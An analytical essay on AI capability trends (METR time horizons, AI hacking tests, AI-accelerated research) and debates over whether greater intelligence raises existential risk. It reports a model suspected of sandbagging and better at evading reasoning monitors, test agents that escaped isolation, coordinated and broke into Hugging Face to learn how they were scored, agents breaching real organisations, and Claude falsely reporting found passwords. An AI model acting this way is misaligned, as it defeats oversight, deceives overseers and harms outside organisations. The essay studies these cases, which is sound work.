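In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. They also described harm from AI systems acting on their own as speculative. Both judgements were reasonable then but soon became outdated.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's safety document for the model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also did slightly worse on some of the biological tests, which made Mowshowitz wonder whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. He offers no direct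 evidence, and scores can fall for other reasons.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model may have known it was being tested. High scores remain good evidence of ability, since a model can hide a skill much more easily than it can fake one.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Testing the narrowing claim on AI systems requires a measure that works for both old and new models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human.

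METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes a type of average, the geometric mean, of the times of those who succeed. If one person needed an hour and another four hours, the task would count as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR relies on estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

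$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model has an even chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be very different. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly two hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code well might need much less time.

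### The values for 2025 and 2026

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January, after increasing its collection from 170 tasks to 228.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
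| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the figures for the most recent of these models are probably somewhat too high. Later models have much longer horizons. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but warns that the number is noisy. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

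The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR calculated 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 196 days per doubling, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at 89 days it grows about 17-fold. A working year, roughly 2,000 hours, is about 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. Models would reach that length in about four years at the slower rate and in less than two at the faster one.

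Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time of models' horizons since 2024, from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, although the model had not changed.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked how hard the tasks are for AI and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. But the later growth was outside that range, and the horizon still rose about 12-fold in the year between Claude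 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every hundred days.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond nearly all the data, so the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Similarly, a teacher who gives an easy exam to a very good class learns that the pupils are good but not how good.

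METR now marks all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so readers cannot tell from its chart whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026. The margin of error was already wide below 16 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 2.3 times the estimate.

METR responded by writing harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new set of results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered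 none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The reason is probably how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check within seconds whether a model has broken into a practice system.

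### Simulated attacks and OpenAI's Critical level

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026 a model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version completed them in 6 of 10.

With only ten runs each, luck alone would have given the newer version a lead at least this large nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good. The more important result is that a model could complete the sequence at all. If every step were equally hard and the model got only one try at each, finishing 3 runs out of 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step, and finishing 6 out of 10 about 98.4 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would finish only about 3 times in 100. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore turn a model that almost never completes a long attack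 into one that usually does.

A simulated attack is still easier in some ways than a real one. Staff at a real company may notice the intrusion halfway through and disconnect the machines, and a failed attempt may lead them to expect another.

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, Critical covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was rating its own product and might want to advertise how powerful it is, but the classification also obliges the company to add costly safeguards, and OpenAI restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, are at the same level.

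A developer that rates its model Critical for cyberattacks can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is unable to carry them out. OpenAI released the models anyway, arguing that its safeguards are strong enough, so the public now has to judge those safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. A company may do more or less than its policy promises, but these policies give outsiders little reason for confidence.

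### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

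The agents showed competence in getting out of a closed environment, coordinating on a large scale and entering a technology company's systems. It is less clear that they were confused. A student who breaks into the examiner's office to read the marking scheme has a terrible sense of proportion, but he may understand what an exam is for. If the agents had learned in training to aim at high scores, the break-in was a sensible way to pursue the wrong goal, and more intelligent agents would have done it better.

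Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. People had set up the tests wrongly, which let the agents reach real targets. If the agents took those targets for part of the exercise, they were good at hacking but wrong about where they were. The PocketOS agent had made the same kind of mistake. If Anthropic's agents instead realised that the targets were real and carried on, they had no confusion that greater intelligence could have corrected. A breach looks the same from outside in either case, so investigators have to examine the agents' recorded reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide.

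Neither company's agents caused anything close to a catastrophe, but they showed that a model can break into a real organisation without an attacker directing it.

Competence and confusion also appear together in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent and very unwise. He says it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is close to the brilliant but foolish AI that Pinker thought absurd. However, Mowshowitz relies largely on users' impressions, and he also suspects that the model aims for whatever an automated grader would reward. If so, the problem is with the model's goals, and users could easily mistake it for a lack of understanding.

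### Success at 80 per cent

Most work needs better than an even chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models' horizons were about five times shorter at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent. METR's original figures for GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent and about 4 hours at 80.

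Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon much more. GPT-5's two figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.8, which gives a horizon of roughly half a minute at 99 per cent reliability, though this is only an extrapolation from the fitted curve. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

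METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace. If they double every four months, a fivefold gap amounts to a delay of about nine months.

The gap also limits attackers less than it limits companies. A company that uses an agent to pay its staff needs the agent to be right every month, but a hacker can try again after a failure. Retrying won't help against a target the model always fails on, but an attacker with many possible targets can move on to another.

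### AI systems that do AI research

An AI system that could do AI research well would speed up the growth of every other AI ability, including the dangerous ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. According to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If both central estimates are right, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.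 Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and still directed the work.

The figure of two attracted attention because of a promise Anthropic had made, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one, and in August it said it did not believe it had reached that point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that it looks as if the company has now passed it. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased what they found.

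However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR reports that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

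The technologist Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain it, so the two accounts conflict at least partly. The evidence that might settle the matter is secret.

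Research done by AI alone looks much weaker. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This evidence is limited, since there were only two cases and the judges already had their own answers, but it fits METR's finding that models are better at carrying out a project than at judging what is worth doing. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, so this may have changed somewhat.

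### The dispute over real work

Naam mainly objects that the famous charts measure the wrong thing. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its models succeeded at real research tasks inside the company, and he read the results for January to July as flat. In November, after OpenAI released a longer series with a revised method, he made the milder claim that growth was far slower than forecasters had predicted.

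He calculates that, on real work, models were 80 per cent reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, at about nine hours and six hours respectively.

Part of the difference arises because METR's figures come from timing people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. This would leave a threefold or fourfold difference to be explained by messy instructions and results that a computer can't check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole.

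If ability at real work were behind but growing just as fast, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 20 months, with one doubling every four months. Naam thinks it is growing more slowly and that the gap is widening. This is the most important part of his argument, and it relies on a short data series from one company. Researchers may also give better models harder jobs of the same length, which could keep the success rate level while ability rises, and this is hard to correct for.

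A test from outside the large AI companies supports him on the level of AI ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's own index of ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

None of this protects much against hacking by AI systems, because hacking resembles the benchmarks more than it resembles office work. The goal is clear, the target responds immediately, and success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the result.

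### From digital skill to physical harm

An AI system's skill in one area is a fairly weak guide to its skill in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon to other kinds of task, including driving a car and operating a computer, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends in these areas but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity but one level lower, at High, for biology and chemistry.

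AI agents' physical skills will probably keep lagging behind their hacking skills, because laboratory work gives them far fewer chances to practise than a simulated network does. But when a physical process already runs on software, an agent needs no laboratory skills to disrupt it, for example by switching off a pump.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. One estimate put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Most of the machines were working again within about ten days. An attacker would have chosen a worse moment and tried to prevent the repairs, but killing a million people would still have required far more damage.

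Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. But the survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, so a purely digital attack about 20 times as costly as the CrowdStrike failure would qualify even if nobody died.

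## Whether more intelligence lowers or raises the total risk

Greater intelligence protects against accidents but also helps attackers. A calculation with invented figures shows how these two effects can combine. It uses the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose the hazard from error starts at 1 per cent a year and halves with each step up in the intelligence available to everyone. The hazard from attack starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles with each step. Misaligned AI systems count as attackers here. After $n$ steps the total, in per cent per year, is

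$$h(n) = \frac{1}{2^n} + 0.1 \times 2^n$$

| Steps | Error | Attack | Total | Total if defences stop nine attacks in ten | Total if defences double in strength at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.925 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.6 | 1.66 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

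Without extra defences, more intelligence lowers the total risk for about two steps and raises it after that. A world that stayed at the starting level would have a 33 per cent chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe. The chance would be 52 per cent for a world that stayed two steps above that level, and 19 per cent for one that stayed four steps above it.

If error starts at $E$ and attack at $A$, the total is lowest where the two hazards are equal, which happens at

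$$n^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{E}{A}$$

This puts the safest point at about 1.7 steps for the figures above. Defences that stop nine attacks in ten move it to about 3.3 steps, but the total risk still rises after that. But if defences double in strength at each step, the hazard from attack stays at 0.1 per cent and more intelligence always lowers the total. A defence that improves along with the attackers therefore lowers risk much more in the long run than a strong one that stays the same.

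Nobody has measured these hazards or knows how many steps the world has already taken. The assumption that error halves at each step may also be too optimistic, since cleverer people build more powerful technology, which can cause accidents of its own.

### Risks that build up and risks of a transition

A hazard rate suits dangers that build up year by year, but some dangers come mainly from a single change. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a condition, so it grows with the time people spend in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and it does not necessarily grow if the move takes longer. The usual example is the creation of superintelligence.

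The distinction matters for cognitive enhancement, or improving people's ability to think. Enhancement would probably speed up science, including AI research. Suppose superintelligence is 60 years away, the background hazard is 0.65 per cent a year, and the transition has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of getting through both is about 61 per cent. If enhancement halved the wait and changed nothing else, that chance would rise to 74 per cent. But it would fall below 61 per cent if the shorter wait left people so badly prepared that the transition risk rose above 26 per cent.

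Bostrom thinks that smarter people would handle the transition to superintelligence better. Trial and error can solve many technical problems, but the first attempt to control a superintelligence may have to succeed. Solving that problem in advance takes foresight, and intelligence should help more with foresight than with trial and error. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, includes the argument that enhancing human intelligence would prepare people for superintelligence. It also includes the opposite worry, that enhancement is dangerous because it is a path to superintelligence.

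According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, he judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. If he is right, a shorter wait avoids very little risk, and the case for enhancement depends almost entirely on better preparation. The post also reports an objection from a reader, Kenzi Amodei, based on the Great Filter, which is whatever explains why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations. If most civilisations destroy themselves before they spread through space, the background risks may be higher than they look. A hostile superintelligence would be a poor explanation for the lack of signs, since it might spread through space itself.

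Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a risky operation. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first. Bostrom mentions earlier work by Binder that gives an exact rule for this kind of choice. Let $h$ be the background hazard and $S(t)$ the chance that the transition goes well if it begins at time $t$. The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is $e^{-ht}S(t)$, which is highest when

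$$\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)} = h$$

If the background risk is 0.65 per cent a year and the chance of a safe transition is 90 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above about 90.6 per cent.

Bostrom's own figures are much more favourable to launching a superintelligence. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent medicine could extend this to 1,400. If $x$ is the probability that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when $(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$, so he would accept any risk below about 97 per cent. If medicine could add only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

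These limits do not mean that superintelligence would lower the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom counts only people already alive and treats a death from old age as the same kind of loss as a death in a catastrophe. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of human extinction would pass his test. Someone who cares about future generations would count extinction as a much greater loss, and Bostrom leaves that view for later work.

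Some people want more human intelligence but not superintelligence. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to guide the world through the transition. They evidently think human intelligence is still below its safest level.

### Whether harm is easier than protection

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are more worried about what cleverer people would do. In a 2008 paper they argued as follows:

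1. It is easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do it.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse until somebody can.

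In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) use a car to illustrate the first step of their argument, that it is easier to kill people than to save them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but most will never have a chance to save that many. They also compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes any one card.

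In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris calls the claim that harming is easier than helping "totally implausible". On a flight to Detroit in December 2009, the passenger Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved the 290 people on board. Vaccination has saved far more lives. Harris adds that if a madman could destroy the world in an instant, somebody else could save it just as quickly by killing him first.

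Persson and Savulescu reply that killing the madman saves the world only until the next one comes along. This is their best point, because a defence that stops each attacker 99 per cent of the time has only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attackers. The car example is weaker, because it shows only that people often have the opportunity to do harm. Nearly all drivers have that opportunity and hardly any take it, so the example doesn't show how much harm would result from making people more capable.

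An attacker may also be able to use new knowledge sooner than a defender can, because an attack has to work only once, while a defence has to reach everyone who might be attacked. The same amount of intelligence could therefore be much more dangerous if it arrives quickly. Suppose defences double in strength with each step in intelligence but always take four years to catch up. If a step takes four years, defenders are one step behind, and the yearly hazard from attack in the opening calculation settles at 0.2 per cent. If a step takes one year, they are four steps behind, and the hazard settles at 1.6 per cent.

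Harris also defends cognitive enhancement on the grounds that malice is only one source of disaster. He cites Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its "global village idiots", and argues that moral improvement would do nothing about them, or about asteroids and new diseases. He thinks cognitive enhancement might, and that people die every year it is delayed whom better medicine could have saved. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is dangerous. They also deny wanting to halt cognitive enhancement, since finding safe ways to improve people's morals would itself take a great deal of science.

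They still disagree, partly about whether greater intelligence makes people morally better. Harris thinks that racism, for example, depends on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right but do something else. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of this debate, cites Adam Carter and Emma Gordon's view that moral and cognitive enhancement are too closely connected to judge separately. In the calculation, the hazard from attack would stay level if each step in intelligence doubled attackers' ability but halved the number of people willing to attack. The many engineers among violent extremists suggest that education alone does not have this effect, though education is not the same as intelligence.

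### The reversal test

In 2009 the futurist Jamais Cascio argued in *The Atlantic* that people could survive dangers such as pandemics and climate change by using technology and drugs to become more intelligent. His article started an online dispute among people who worried about existential risk. Critics thought that the worst dangers came from fairly intelligent people who meant well, such as the scientists developing nanotechnology and AI, and that having more of these people would increase the risk.

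Defenders of enhancement answered with the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord had published in 2006. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If both changes seem bad, they need a reason to think the present level is the best one. Otherwise they may simply be attached to the way things are. Here, someone who thinks more intelligence would make the world more dangerous should ask whether putting lead, which damages children's brains, in the water supply would make it safer.

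The test does not prove that more intelligence is safer. In the opening calculation, someone who thinks the world is near the second step can consistently oppose both raising and lowering intelligence. But they need evidence for that belief, because there is no obvious reason why the average intelligence that evolution happened to produce would be the safest for a world with nuclear weapons.

One participant in the dispute suggested that existential risk would fall drastically if nobody had an IQ above 100. The reply was that yearly risk might fall, but people would lose any hope of escaping it permanently. A civilisation with a constant 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year has only an even chance of lasting 693 years, and it will almost certainly end eventually. Suppose instead that a more intelligent civilisation has a yearly risk of 1 per cent for 50 years, and that the risk then halves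 every 50 years. It is in much more danger at first, but it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. More intelligence can therefore raise the risk this century and lower it over all time, provided that the yearly risk keeps falling.

The participants also noticed that raising everyone's intelligence would enlarge the most intelligent groups by the largest proportion. If the average IQ rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the number of people above 130 would roughly double, but the number above 145 would nearly triple. This would help if inventing a dangerous technology took an IQ of 130 and making it safe took 145, but hurt if the requirements were reversed. Real projects also depend on money and teamwork, so nobody can set such thresholds precisely. Still, the average matters less than who becomes more capable and what they work on.

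### Bostrom's urn

In the opening calculation, the danger from attack grows smoothly, but a single invention could raise it suddenly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

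Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In this scenario, governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated all the world's glass, and extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nobody knew this before physicists investigated, so Bostrom considers it lucky that bombs can't be made from common materials.

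Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no world authority can solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

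Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, and more intelligence would affect them differently. It would help most against an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. An equally large mistake about whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere could have killed everyone.

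Greater intelligence would help less with bad incentives. If a new weapon let a country strike first without retaliation, either of two intelligent governments might attack for fear that the other would. If millions of people each gained a little from an activity that slowly ruined the climate, they could all understand the problem and still continue. Such cases call for enforceable agreements.

More intelligence would be harmful if it made mass destruction easy. Bostrom's most worrying example is a disease that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years after that became possible, since groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have already looked for weapons of this kind.

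The urn also weakens the argument for hurrying through a dangerous period. Suppose inventors draw 100 balls a year and 1 in 50,000 is black, which makes the hazard 0.2 per cent a year. If greater intelligence doubles the pace, the yearly hazard doubles too, but the risk of each draw is unchanged, so a civilisation takes the same total risk to reach a given level of technology. That total would fall if people could recognise a black ball before drawing it, or had a defence ready.

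Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He argues that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect the world against every kind of black ball. For some inventions this would mean watching everybody all the time. Such a system could become a permanent tyranny, which would also be an existential catastrophe, so it would have to prevent more risk than it created.

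### Klotz and the asteroid

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence, which works in almost any domain, may be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the species that has it. He calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves in several ways, while horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without general intelligence.

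Klotz adds that intelligence does not seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions. When an asteroid hit Earth 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out. The survivors tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. He also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are more likely to go extinct because they reproduce slowly.

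The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a single species against a whole group of species, most of which have disappeared. As Klotz acknowledges, it also picks a long-lived group and ignores the countless unintelligent species that died out quickly. The evidence about mass extinctions concerns animals that differed only slightly in intelligence, and none of them could have foreseen the asteroid.

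Creatures can also endanger themselves without intelligence. In 1944 the US Coast Guard brought 29 reindeer to St Matthew Island, off Alaska. With no predators, they multiplied to about 6,000 by 1963, ate most of the lichen that kept them alive in winter, and then starved. By 1966 only 42 were left, and the herd eventually died out. This was one population, not a whole species, so Klotz may still be right that only humans can threaten their own species everywhere at once.

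Asteroids are the fairest test of Klotz's argument, because only an intelligent species can do anything about them. He calls this the most compelling objection to his view but also calls it speculative, since no species has yet prevented its own extinction. The objection became less speculative in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. This showed that the principle works, but people could not yet deflect an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, in the same way, because it would have roughly 240,000 times the volume.

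Klotz's better reply is that asteroids must be weighed against the dangers that intelligence creates. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. His estimate for all causes is 1 in 6, nearly all of it from human activity. Even if he overstates the human-made risk a hundredfold, it would still be much larger than the natural risk. *Extinction of the human species*, an evidence review, also concludes that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely. Its conclusions about human-made threats are far less certain, and it expresses doubt that nuclear war or pandemics could kill everyone.

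On present estimates, the ability to deflect asteroids offsets only a tiny part of the risk that intelligence has created. The balance could change over a very long time. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in 100 million years, so to last a billion years, a species will almost certainly need to prevent one. But it will survive long enough to benefit only if it first reduces the risk it creates for itself to a very low level.

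Klotz's choice of measure also affects the result. He judges intelligence mainly by whether a species survives, so he gives little weight to the eradication of smallpox, which never threatened to wipe out humanity. But smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. By eradicating it, people used intelligence to prevent natural catastrophes on a huge scale, even if intelligence has also made extinction more likely.

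He concludes that even an AI with the right goals could inherit the same tendency, because its power to change the world might exceed its ability to foresee the results. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from human history. Humans gained dangerous technology with whatever foresight evolution had given them, while AI developers can to some extent choose which abilities to build first. Klotz would answer that nobody yet knows how to separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones.

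### AI in computer attack and defence

Computer security is the easiest field in which to study whether defences can keep pace, since attackers and defenders both already use AI there. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. But a software company can use the same model as a hacker to find the same flaws in its own program.

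Defenders had a clear success in August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The teams' AI systems searched large open-source programs without human help. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found working passwords when it had not.

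Neither case measures whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The competition had no attacker trying to exploit a flaw before it was repaired, and Anthropic could describe only the attack it had caught. The evidence from 2026 is more worrying, since models have completed long simulated attacks and broken into real organisations. But a test of attack alone doesn't show how much better the targets would have done with equally good AI. OpenAI's decision to restrict its strongest model's hacking abilities makes sense if defenders mainly need time to find and repair their own flaws first.

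A simple model shows why better tools might help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and a tool finds each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The company runs the tool before release and repairs everything it finds. An attacker then runs an equally good tool on what is left. The chance that he finds at least one flaw is

$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-p)\bigr)^{20}$$

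The attacker's chance of finding a flaw the company missed is 18 per cent if the tool finds 1 flaw in 100, because the attacker hardly ever finds anything. It rises to 99.7 per cent if the tool finds half of them, and falls back to 18 per cent if the tool finds 99 in 100, because the company has left so little to find.

The model overstates how well the defenders would do, because it assumes that the company goes first and repairs every flaw at once. Many hospitals and water companies run old software that nobody maintains, and may take months to install a repair. Rushing repairs is also dangerous, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. Still, software has the great advantage that a company can copy a successful repair to millions of machines within hours.

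### Why biology may be different

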